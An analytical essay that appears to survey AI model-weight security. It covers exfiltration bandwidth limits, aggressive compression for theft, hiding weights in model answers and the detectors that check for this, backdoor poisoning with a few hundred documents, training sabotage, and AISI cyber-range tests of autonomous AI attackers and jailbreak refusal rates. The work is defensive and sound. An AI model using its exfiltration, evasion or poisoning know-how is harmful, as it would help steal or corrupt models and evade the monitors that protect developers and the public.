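Nobody in this debate claims that today's companies could stop a determined superpower. RAND (2024) called it "currently not feasible" to protect models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Experts disagree about whether companies could ever stop such an attacker at a bearable cost.

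*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* uses "security doomers" as a half-joking name for people who believe either that no company can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that protection is possible but would slow research too much to be worth the effort. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote the essay soon after the company released GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

The argument that model weights can't be secured against states relies mostly on past failures. Brundage mentions the Chinese theft of millions of security clearance applications from the US government, foreign access to American critical infrastructure, and the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. These cases show that states can get into places whose owners tried hard to keep them out, but they are weaker evidence that states can steal weights. The Natanz attackers had to get a program into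 the plant without needing to take terabytes of data out. The clearance theft is a closer comparison because the thieves did remove a large amount of data. However, many officials need to look up individual records in a personnel database, whereas hardly anyone needs to read a model's weights in full.

A stronger reason for pessimism is the complexity of AI systems. Each company relies on code, chips and services from many suppliers, all of which change constantly. In her talk, Thiergart agreed that complexity is the central difficulty and said that reaching SL5 would require companies to simplify their systems radically. She said it was an open question whether a company could serve a model to users at SL5 at all. RAND requires complete isolation but exempts copies in production use, and says that more research is needed to protect them. The pessimists' case is therefore much stronger for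 a model that millions of people use than for one that a company keeps for its own research.

### The price in speed

Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival in the main area of competition, so a security measure that slowed one company by half would be untenable. Researchers who found its security rules unbearable could also leave for a competitor.

How serious this is depends on the size of the slowdown. A company that is four months ahead and then slows to half speed loses its lead in eight months if its rival keeps working at full speed. If the measures slow it by only a tenth, the lead lasts 40 months. None of the expert panels measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow research. RAND found that estimates of the costs and benefits of the most burdensome measures varied greatly, so calling the slowdown "ruinous" is a guess.

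Some familiar government security methods would clearly be impractical for AI companies. Brundage points out that companies can't require security clearances for everyone, because many of their most important employees are not citizens. Thiergart makes the same point in a talk, and adds that clearances take too long, that separating secret projects in the usual way would be prohibitively expensive, and that engineers don't want to move to the desert to live beside a data center. These are good arguments against copying the rules of a nuclear weapons laboratory, but weaker ones against protections that don't affect most employees' work.

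A company that tightens its security alone falls behind all its rivals. If all American companies had to do the same, they would keep roughly the same positions relative to each other, although Chinese companies would still gain on them. Brundage wants governments to fund some of the research into security tools and companies to share the results, because a company that develops these tools alone pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. He does not estimate how much this would reduce the burden of tighter security.

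In the discussions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held, some people stressed the need for strong security and others its cost, but they generally accepted both. They differed over whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption. The answer could therefore change as models become more capable, even if security technology stays the same.

### Protecting the weights in particular

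Brundage would concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models. He suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, since a researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. For weights, he thinks a company can build cables and hardware that let only certain kinds of data through, in limited amounts. Researchers could still talk to each other and use the model, so this approach avoids much of the objection that security is too burdensome.

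It also depends on the outbound limits that divided RAND's experts. Brundage says he has yet to see an argument that such a system is impossible, but that is far from having one that works. He acknowledges that confidential computing could not yet handle models as large as those companies offer to the public, and that nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers.

Brundage argues that strong security can succeed, citing nuclear weapons, which nobody has stolen and used against a city, and the private keys that underpin secure internet connections. Nuclear weapons support his choice of target better than his general optimism. Guards have kept the weapons safe, but Soviet spies obtained design information from the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, much as a spy today might obtain know-how from a company whose weights are secure. The private keys are a closer match, because people benefit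 from them constantly without seeing them. But a key is small enough to fit inside one specially protected device, while a large model's weights are spread across the memory of many chips that use them for every answer. In 2024, RAND was still recommending that someone develop equivalent hardware for AI.

Critics also ask why a state would steal weights if it could distil the model by training its own on the model's answers. Brundage replies that distillation doesn't always produce an equally good model, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it did learn partly from one of them. RAND's scores give him some support, since distillation rates only a 2 for OC4 and a 3 for OC5. Securing the weights would then still deny a thief something valuable, though less than the model's full value, since the thief could still distil a weaker model.

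Know-how is a more serious gap in the proposal. Brundage argues that algorithmic secrets are valuable only to someone with the hardware to use them, and that governments can control hardware fairly well. This argument offers little reassurance about China, which has large clusters of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. If they are right, a company could follow Brundage's advice perfectly and still lose the insights a rival superpower most wanted.

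Brundage also differs from the pessimists in requiring only that stealing a model cost much more than recreating it, not that theft be impossible. A company could meet this standard without stopping every OC5 operation, as long as those operations cost enough. But the standard gets harder to meet as training becomes more expensive. RAND's upper limit for an OC5 operation is $1 billion, roughly what the Stuxnet attack on Natanz reportedly cost. If a state has to spend that much to steal a model it could train for $300 million, it would do better to train its own. If the next model costs $5 billion to train and the company's defences haven't changed, the same $1 billion theft saves the state $4 billion.

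## Experiments on stealing weights and on spoiling a training run

Experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether a company can protect its weights by limiting how much data leaves its facilities. Part of the question is a matter of arithmetic, and researchers have run experiments on some of the rest since 2025.

### How long a limit holds up a thief

Transferring a terabyte of stolen weights takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes 93 days, or about 6 days if the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold.

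| Outbound limit | Data allowed per day | Time to steal one terabyte | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 1,080 gigabytes | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 gigabytes | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 11 gigabytes | 93 days | 6 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 1.1 gigabytes | 2.5 years | 58 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. A thief who takes only a tenth of it, to hide among legitimate traffic, needs ten times as long. The times also assume that the thief can't raise the limit, so the device that enforces it has to be out of reach of anyone who has broken into the servers.

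A training site can work under a much lower limit on outgoing data than a site that answers users. Eleven gigabytes a day should be plenty for logs and measurements, and the training data and checkpoints can stay on site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company serving a model to the public has to send out far more, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) adds that training keeps the weights on a few tightly managed clusters, while a public service puts copies on many machines, often rented ones.

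Even a training site can't keep bandwidth low on every connection. If several sites train one model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data, so the bandwidth limit has to apply to data leaving the group as a whole. The finished model also has to leave eventually. The operator can carry it out on encrypted drives or open a fast connection for a planned transfer, and a patient thief would wait for that transfer.

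### Compressing a model in order to steal it

Companies compress their models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to run fast. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen file doesn't have to be usable until the thief has repaired the model with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by four researchers including Dan Hendrycks, measured how much smaller this makes the file.

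The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers compressed and reconstructed the model, then trained it on a billion tokens to repair the damage, roughly 0.01 percent of what its makers had used. They repeated the test on a model with 7 billion weights, using only 50 million tokens for the repair. They scored both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent. The compression factors below assume that the original weights take 16 bits each.

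| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The researchers describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance. The exam score supports this fairly well, but their other measure doesn't. On ordinary web text, the model's average log loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it gave the correct token only about two-thirds of its previous probability.

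The larger model lost 22 points even though it was compressed less. It had much less repair training, so the comparison isn't fair, but it doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that larger models are easier to compress. They based that suggestion on compressing Llama-3-70B, a model of 70 billion weights, 160-fold and finding that the reconstructed weights were still close to the originals. They lacked the resources to fully test what the model could still do.

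The thief also gains less from compression if the stolen copy is already compressed. Companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1 bit would shrink the weights by a factor of about four, compared with about sixteen when starting from 16 bits.

### Text leaks slowly and video leaks fast

The same researchers estimated how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4 by hiding the weights in its answers. The thief can only use answers sent to accounts it controls, so the time in days is:

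*T* = (size of the compressed file) / (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can be hidden content)

The calculation assumes a 3.6-terabyte file, at most 200,000 accounts out of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of at most a tenth. The table applies the formula to those upper limits, so its times are close to the shortest a thief could achieve under these assumptions.

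| What each account receives in a day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image, 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding a single image a day helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. A company could therefore improve its security a lot by keeping the language model on separate servers from those that produce images and video, so that only text leaves the machines with the most valuable weights. The researchers suggest this separation.

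Their estimate of the thief's chance of success is less reliable than their estimate of how long the theft takes. They assume that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, so the 188-day theft goes unnoticed 83 percent of the time. With a daily chance of 1 percent, that falls to 15 percent. They acknowledge that their model keeps the risk of detection fixed however much data the thief moves, which is hard to believe for the fastest thefts in the table.

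### Changing the weights to make theft harder

A company could try to make the weights themselves harder to steal, and the compression researchers tested three ways of doing so on small Qwen models. They first trained a model of 1.5 billion weights to be harder to compress. The compressed file took only 3 to 10 percent longer to steal, so a six-day theft would take about six and a half days at most.

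They also examined a proposal to keep rearranging the weights mathematically while the model runs, so that its answers stay the same but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. They found that a thief can largely undo the rearrangement. They recovered one layer easily, although recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

The most successful defence was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read the whole record after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, and the owner has to obtain the stolen weights to read it. It might deter a company from selling a stolen model, but it would do little to deter a state from using one in secret.

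### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues tried to reduce the share of each answer that a thief could use to hide data. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so a second, trusted server that knows the seed can work out which token the model should have chosen. If the answer contains a different token, someone may have changed it to hide data.

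Even without an attack, a repeated run doesn't always reproduce the original answer exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, and AI chips don't always add in the same order, so two runs can differ slightly and produce different tokens when the options are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could change the token at only about 2 percent of positions. Their checker scores each token by how likely it is that rounding alone would have produced it.

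The experiment tested the checker on 500 prompts with models of 3 to 30 billion weights. It counted how many different tokens the checker would have accepted at each position, rather than staging thefts, because that count limits how much any thief could hide there. A thief can send one bit where two tokens would pass and nothing where only one would. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing information. At that rate, stealing one terabyte from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

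Sixteenfold compression would bring the 200 days back down to about 13, but that calculation assumes the thief can read every answer the service sends. The compression study assumes instead that the thief controls 0.2 percent of users and hides data in 10 percent of what they receive. Cutting that 10 percent to 0.5 percent would lengthen the study's 188-day theft through text to about ten years. The checker works on text, so a service that also sends images or video would need a different check for those.

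Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but the checker already has the full answer and can process all the tokens together, which Rinberg and colleagues say is typically three to ten times as efficient. The company also only needs to check a random sample. If a service sends 500 million messages a day and 1 percent of them carry hidden data, checking 0.02 percent of all messages would catch about 1,000 of the messages with hidden data.

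The scheme works only if the checking server, its logs and the choice of which messages to check are all beyond the thief's reach, and if the thief has no other way to send data out, such as a signal in the timing of the answers. The server also needs its own copy of the model, which the company must then guard too. An alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the file from each before anyone can respond.

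The paper gives two false-alarm rates, below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent later on. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens would set off a false alarm 5 percent of the time at a rate of 0.01 percent, and 99 percent of the time at a rate of 1 percent. A security team might tolerate false alarms on 5 percent of honest answers, but it would have to ignore an alarm that went off on nearly all of them.

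### A patient thief inside the noise

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the earlier checker against simulated thefts. The earlier paper had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the new study raised an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. With that rule, the checker missed every theft by a thief who didn't know the seed and raised an alarm on almost all honest traffic. Keri Warr of Anthropic took part in both studies.

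The new detector judges whole answers and adds up weak evidence. Its score starts at 1, rises after an answer with more suspicious mismatches than honest traffic usually shows, and falls after an answer without them. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm is provably below 1 percent, however long it runs, provided the traffic and the machines remain like those used to set it up. A company that updates its software or attracts a new kind of user may have to set it up again.

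The experiment used 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each of four models. The detector never raised a false alarm, and it caught every theft by a thief without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who can reconstruct the seed is much harder to catch, because they can make their changes look like ordinary rounding noise. The table shows how often the detector caught this thief.

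| Model | About 0.01 bits hidden per token | About 0.02 bits | About 0.03 to 0.05 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two models at the bottom are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. Honest runs of these models differed from each other three to four times as often as honest runs of the other two, which makes theft harder to distinguish from normal variation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design causes this difference.

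Undetected leaks at these rates are very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte takes about 260 trillion tokens. If a service wrote a trillion tokens a day and the thief controlled 0.2 percent of them, the theft would take more than 20 years even with 16-fold compression. But a small secret, such as a 256-bit encryption key, would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each, and a thief who steals the right key may find an easier way to the weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a company can narrow this channel but can't close it, because a model that serves users has to answer them.

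### Weights in the memory of a chip

While a model runs, its weights sit in the memory of the AI chips. Someone who operates the building or rents a neighbouring machine may be able to read them there, without having to send them out through the model's answers. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Hermes, in which an observer rebuilt a neural network exactly from the data passing between a server's main processor and its AI chip.

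Confidential computing is the main defence against this. It encrypts data on its way between processor and chip, and stops the cloud company's own software from reading what the customer runs. But according to Jain and colleagues, the chip only restricts access to its memory and does not encrypt the contents, because decrypting the weights every time the model used them would be far too slow. An attacker who probes the hardware directly could therefore still read them. Every machine that handles the model also has to support confidential computing, because the model is unprotected on any machine that doesn't. Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing increases delay by 10 to 20 percent, and say that most models run without this protection.

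CloakLM, the system Jain and colleagues built, scatters the weights around the chip's memory, so that someone who copies the memory gets fragments in no useful order. It needs no new hardware, and they report that Llama and Qwen models ran at almost their normal speed with it. They aim only to make theft harder, because anyone who can read the map of where the pieces are can reassemble them. CloakLM therefore doesn't protect against the thief in the compression study, who has already taken over the server. Jain and colleagues designed it for serving a model and leave training to future work.

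In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts from industry and government ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for further work. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which RAND had recommended in 2024, came eighth. The rankings suggest that, as of 2026, the experts considered neither protection finished. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but doesn't list either area among those that would benefit the company.

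Tampered hardware could also leak weights by itself. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, modified a small radio board so that it hid a model's weights in its normal Wi-Fi signals. They leaked four small models, such as image classifiers, and the largest took less than two hours over a good connection. The board was too small to hold an AI chip, so they supplied the weights from outside. The board leaked one byte per transmission. At a thousand transmissions a second, leaking a terabyte would take over 30 years. The experiment points to a risk for phones and cameras that run small models. For a data center, it shows only that a tampered part can leak data while working normally.

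### Copying a model from the outside

An outsider can also try to learn about a model just by asking it questions. In two examples from the compression study's review of earlier work, this exactly recovered all the weights of a very simple classifier in 2016 and the final layer of a commercial language model in 2024. One layer is a small part of a large language model, and neither result comes close to a full copy of such a model.

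Distillation copies a model's abilities instead of its weights, and according to the review, the distilled model is usually much weaker than the original. Companies can watch for customers who ask suspicious series of questions. However, *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) showed that a well-known detector that checks each customer separately fails when an attacker spreads the questions over many accounts.

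### A few hundred poisoned documents

A saboteur may not have to break in, because developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which outsiders can change.

Researchers used to assume that such an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, so larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to teach the model to write gibberish only after a certain trigger phrase. A hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor.

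The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If the necessary share had stayed the same, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning experiment, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger while still refusing other harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

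This shifts the balance toward attackers, because their work stays about the same as models grow while defenders have more text to search. The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading ones, though, and 250 documents may not be enough for a model a hundred times its size. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a pace that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text.

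A backdoor is also a poor tool for holding back a rival. Souly and colleagues designed their backdoor to leave the model's normal behaviour intact, so the victim would still have an equally capable model. It would suit an attacker who wants the model to misbehave at a chosen moment. These experiments don't show that a few hundred documents could make a model worse at everything.

### Flipped bits and silent errors

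A saboteur with access to the machines could interfere with the training calculation by flipping a bit in one of the model's weights, which can also happen through a fault. In a 16-bit format widely used for training, flipping the last bit changes a weight by less than 1 percent, but flipping the first bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, multiplies or divides it by about 3 × 10³⁸.

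Models seem to tolerate random bit flips fairly well. In the experiment by Barbaza and colleagues, weights stolen over Wi-Fi arrived with some bits wrong. Below a certain error rate, the stolen models were as accurate as the originals. Above it, accuracy fell, and the attackers had to leak the weights several times and take a majority vote on each bit. This suggests that accidental flips may do little harm to small models that have finished training, but an attacker who can choose which bit to flip could do far more damage with a single flip.

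Training is also vulnerable because the chips combine their corrections at every step, so one extremely large value can spread to all of them. But an error that large is easy to notice because the model's predictions suddenly get worse, and the operators can stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Small errors are harder to detect. Chips sometimes return a wrong result without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. If one chip in 10,000 did this (an invented figure), a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about ten of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. The owner of a very large cluster therefore has to check for silent errors even if nobody is attacking it, and the same checks would catch some sabotage. But the owner might also mistake sabotage for a faulty chip and simply replace the part.

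### What checkpoints, replays and signatures catch

Operators have three general ways to protect a run. They can return to an earlier checkpoint, rerun some of the steps on other machines and compare the results, or digitally sign the data, code and checkpoints so that any later change shows up. The table shows what each should catch in principle.

| Interference | Earlier checkpoint | Replay on trusted machines | Signed records |
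|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents from the web | Helps once someone finds and removes them | Misses it, because the replay uses the same documents | Miss it, but show where the documents came from |
| Data altered after collection | Helps once someone notices | Catches it if the replay uses the original data | Catch it |
| Altered training software | Helps once someone notices | Catches it if the replay uses clean software | Catch it |
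| Faulty or tampered chips | Helps once someone notices | Catches errors larger than the rounding noise | Miss it, because the signature covers the wrong result |
| Altered checkpoint | Helps if an older copy is clean | Catches it if the replay covers the step before it | Catch it |

The owner of a training run can undo sabotage by restoring an earlier checkpoint, but has to detect the sabotage some other way first. If a saboteur interferes with a run for six weeks before anyone notices, all the checkpoints from those weeks contain the damage, and the owner loses six weeks of work. An owner who deletes old checkpoints to save space, or to give thieves fewer targets, may have no clean one left.

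Replaying a small random sample of training steps works well against a saboteur who interferes often. In a run of 100,000 steps, replaying 1 percent of them gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one of 500 altered steps. With only ten altered steps, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The owner also has to distinguish tampering from rounding noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had the same difficulty when checking answers, where reruns without tampering disagreed on 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens. An owner can reduce the noise by forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but this usually slows them down.

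Checking a signature takes little compute and detects even small changes, but it proves only that nothing has changed since someone signed. It doesn't help if the data was already bad or if the saboteur has stolen the signing key. An insider with permission to change the training software can also sign a harmful change.

### Noticing a slightly worse model

Abecassis, the critic of mutual sabotage, expected developers to notice interference because they follow a run closely. Whether they would depends a good deal on what they measure. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. The choice of measure also mattered in the compression experiment, which did not involve sabotage. At 1.15 bits per weight, the model's exam score fell by less than 2 points, which a developer might put down to chance, while its predictions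 of ordinary text became clearly worse.

In that experiment, the researchers could compare the damaged model with an undamaged one. The owner of a sabotaged run can only compare the result with a forecast from smaller runs, because nobody pays for a second, identical run for comparison. If the model performs slightly below the forecast, the most likely explanations are poor data or badly chosen settings, and the team may spend weeks adjusting those.

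However, damage small enough to pass as bad luck may delay a rival too little to be worth a saboteur's effort. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as estimated for 2012 to 2023, wasting a tenth of a run's computing power sets the developers back about five weeks. To set them back a year, the saboteur would have to waste almost two-thirds of it, which they would almost certainly notice.

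## Tests of AI systems as attackers and as defenders

RAND's scores describe what people could do in 2024. AI models can now carry out long attacks without human help, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without harming anyone.

In an older kind of test, the capture-the-flag task, a model must exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of data. AISI found that no model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025, but that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. These tasks test single skills, whereas a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, and AISI built its ranges to test whether a model can put those steps together.

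### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones, a range built by AISI, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI later added harder ranges, and the hardest so far is Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
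|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first Mythos result comes from The Decoder, which gave GPT-5.5 only 2 successes in 10. The other results for the two earlier ranges come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

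A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can make it much more likely to finish a whole attack on a range. If the 32 steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at 96.3 percent of steps to finish 3 attacks in 10, and at 98.4 percent to finish 6 in 10. Models can retry failed steps, so the success rate they need on each try is lower, but a small improvement can still make a large difference.

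The Zero Energy cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI told the models only that they had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

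GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but an attacker who pays $168 per attempt can afford some failures.

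Constantin adds that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI, a model gets this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second ability.

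### How fast the models are improving

AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length doubled every eight months, or nearly tripled every year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth per year. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends, but could not say whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

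Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month figure only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figure is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for general software tasks, using results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. AISI is running out of difficult tasks, which is a bigger problem. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. The set can therefore hardly measure the stronger Astra models.

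### What the ranges leave out

AISI's early ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI planned to add software that detects attacks on individual machines, and a response to attacks in progress.

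Zero Energy includes only part of this. It has automated protection on its machines but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security lists other limits. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest security updates.

A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models had no login credentials. The current results are better evidence of what a model can do after an initial break-in than of whether it can break in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test the next version from starting points both outside and inside the network.

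AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results. It is less clearly true of their chances against a company that monitors its network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

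The length of an attack would matter if a security team were watching for intruders. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the team has a 10 percent chance of noticing the intruder in any hour. An attack of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then go unnoticed about 1 percent of the time. The chance of going unnoticed would be 20 percent at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and 57 percent for the fastest run. Speed could therefore be as valuable to an attacker as skill, although a faster attack might be easier to notice.

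Tests on real systems are less one-sided. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them.

None of these tests involved stealing a large file. An intruder with administrative control of a research network would still have to get terabytes of weights past any limit on outgoing data, and moving through the network faster would do little to shorten the transfer.

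### The same models in defenders' hands

Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and then fix the flaws it finds. AISI tried this with several leading models on a test copy of its own systems, and every model found some worth fixing. AISI expects that any recent language model would be useful for this.

Defenders may also find it easier to use the best models. NCC Group, a security company, points out that attackers have to hide their activity, which makes the leading commercial models harder for them to use. Developers also give defenders extra access. In May 2026, OpenAI extended access to GPT-5.5-Cyber to more vetted security professionals, according to infosecge's blog post *The AI cyber race*.

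Other users face the models' safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working on Astra, an attacker who tried ten different tricks would have a 59 percent chance that at least one worked. However, a complete attack takes many requests, and each gives OpenAI another chance to notice and close the account.

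This head start may last only months. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A state that stole a leading model's weights wouldn't have to wait for open models to catch up. It could also remove the model's safeguards and use it for its next theft.

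Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes finding and exploiting flaws as much easier than patching them. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days. Outsiders can't tell how close AI companies come to meeting that advice, because the companies don't publish how long they take to patch flaws.

### Whether security becomes a spending race

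If a model finds more flaws the longer it runs, security could depend on who can pay for more searching. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, raises this concern in *Tipping the Scales* (September 2025), arguing that defenders may not be able to afford the strongest models everywhere. He writes that older automated tools cost almost nothing to run on one more machine, which had helped defenders with large networks. He also argues that complex software has so many flaws that better tools will keep finding more.

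He thought AI helped defenders on the whole, because it works quickly and at a scale that human teams can't match. The spending race was one of several things that might change that.

The 2026 results support part of Withers's argument. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and found that they would probably do better with more. But the price of a successful attack on Zero Energy fell by about 60 percent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. At $168 a run, a company could attack 1,000 networks of that size every week for about $8.7 million a year. An attacker who chose one of them would pay a thousandth as much, but a company that builds clusters for billions of dollars can easily afford the larger sum. If a thorough search cost $100,000, the same programme would cost $5.2 billion a year, and his worry would be justified.

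Model quality seems to have mattered more than computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Sol might have succeeded with much more computing power, but the contrast suggests that the advantage goes to whoever gets the newest model first. That favours the companies that train these models, because they can use each one on their own networks before anyone else has it.

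Withers's other warning, about attacks that need no human direction, now looks more urgent. He wrote that AI systems showed only early signs of being able to carry out complex operations alone, but seven months later Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. He also noted that human attackers usually have to keep sending commands into a network, which gives defenders traffic to detect. A model that can act alone needs less outside contact, so isolating a training cluster could protect it less, especially since the cluster has plenty of chips on which an intruder could run a model.

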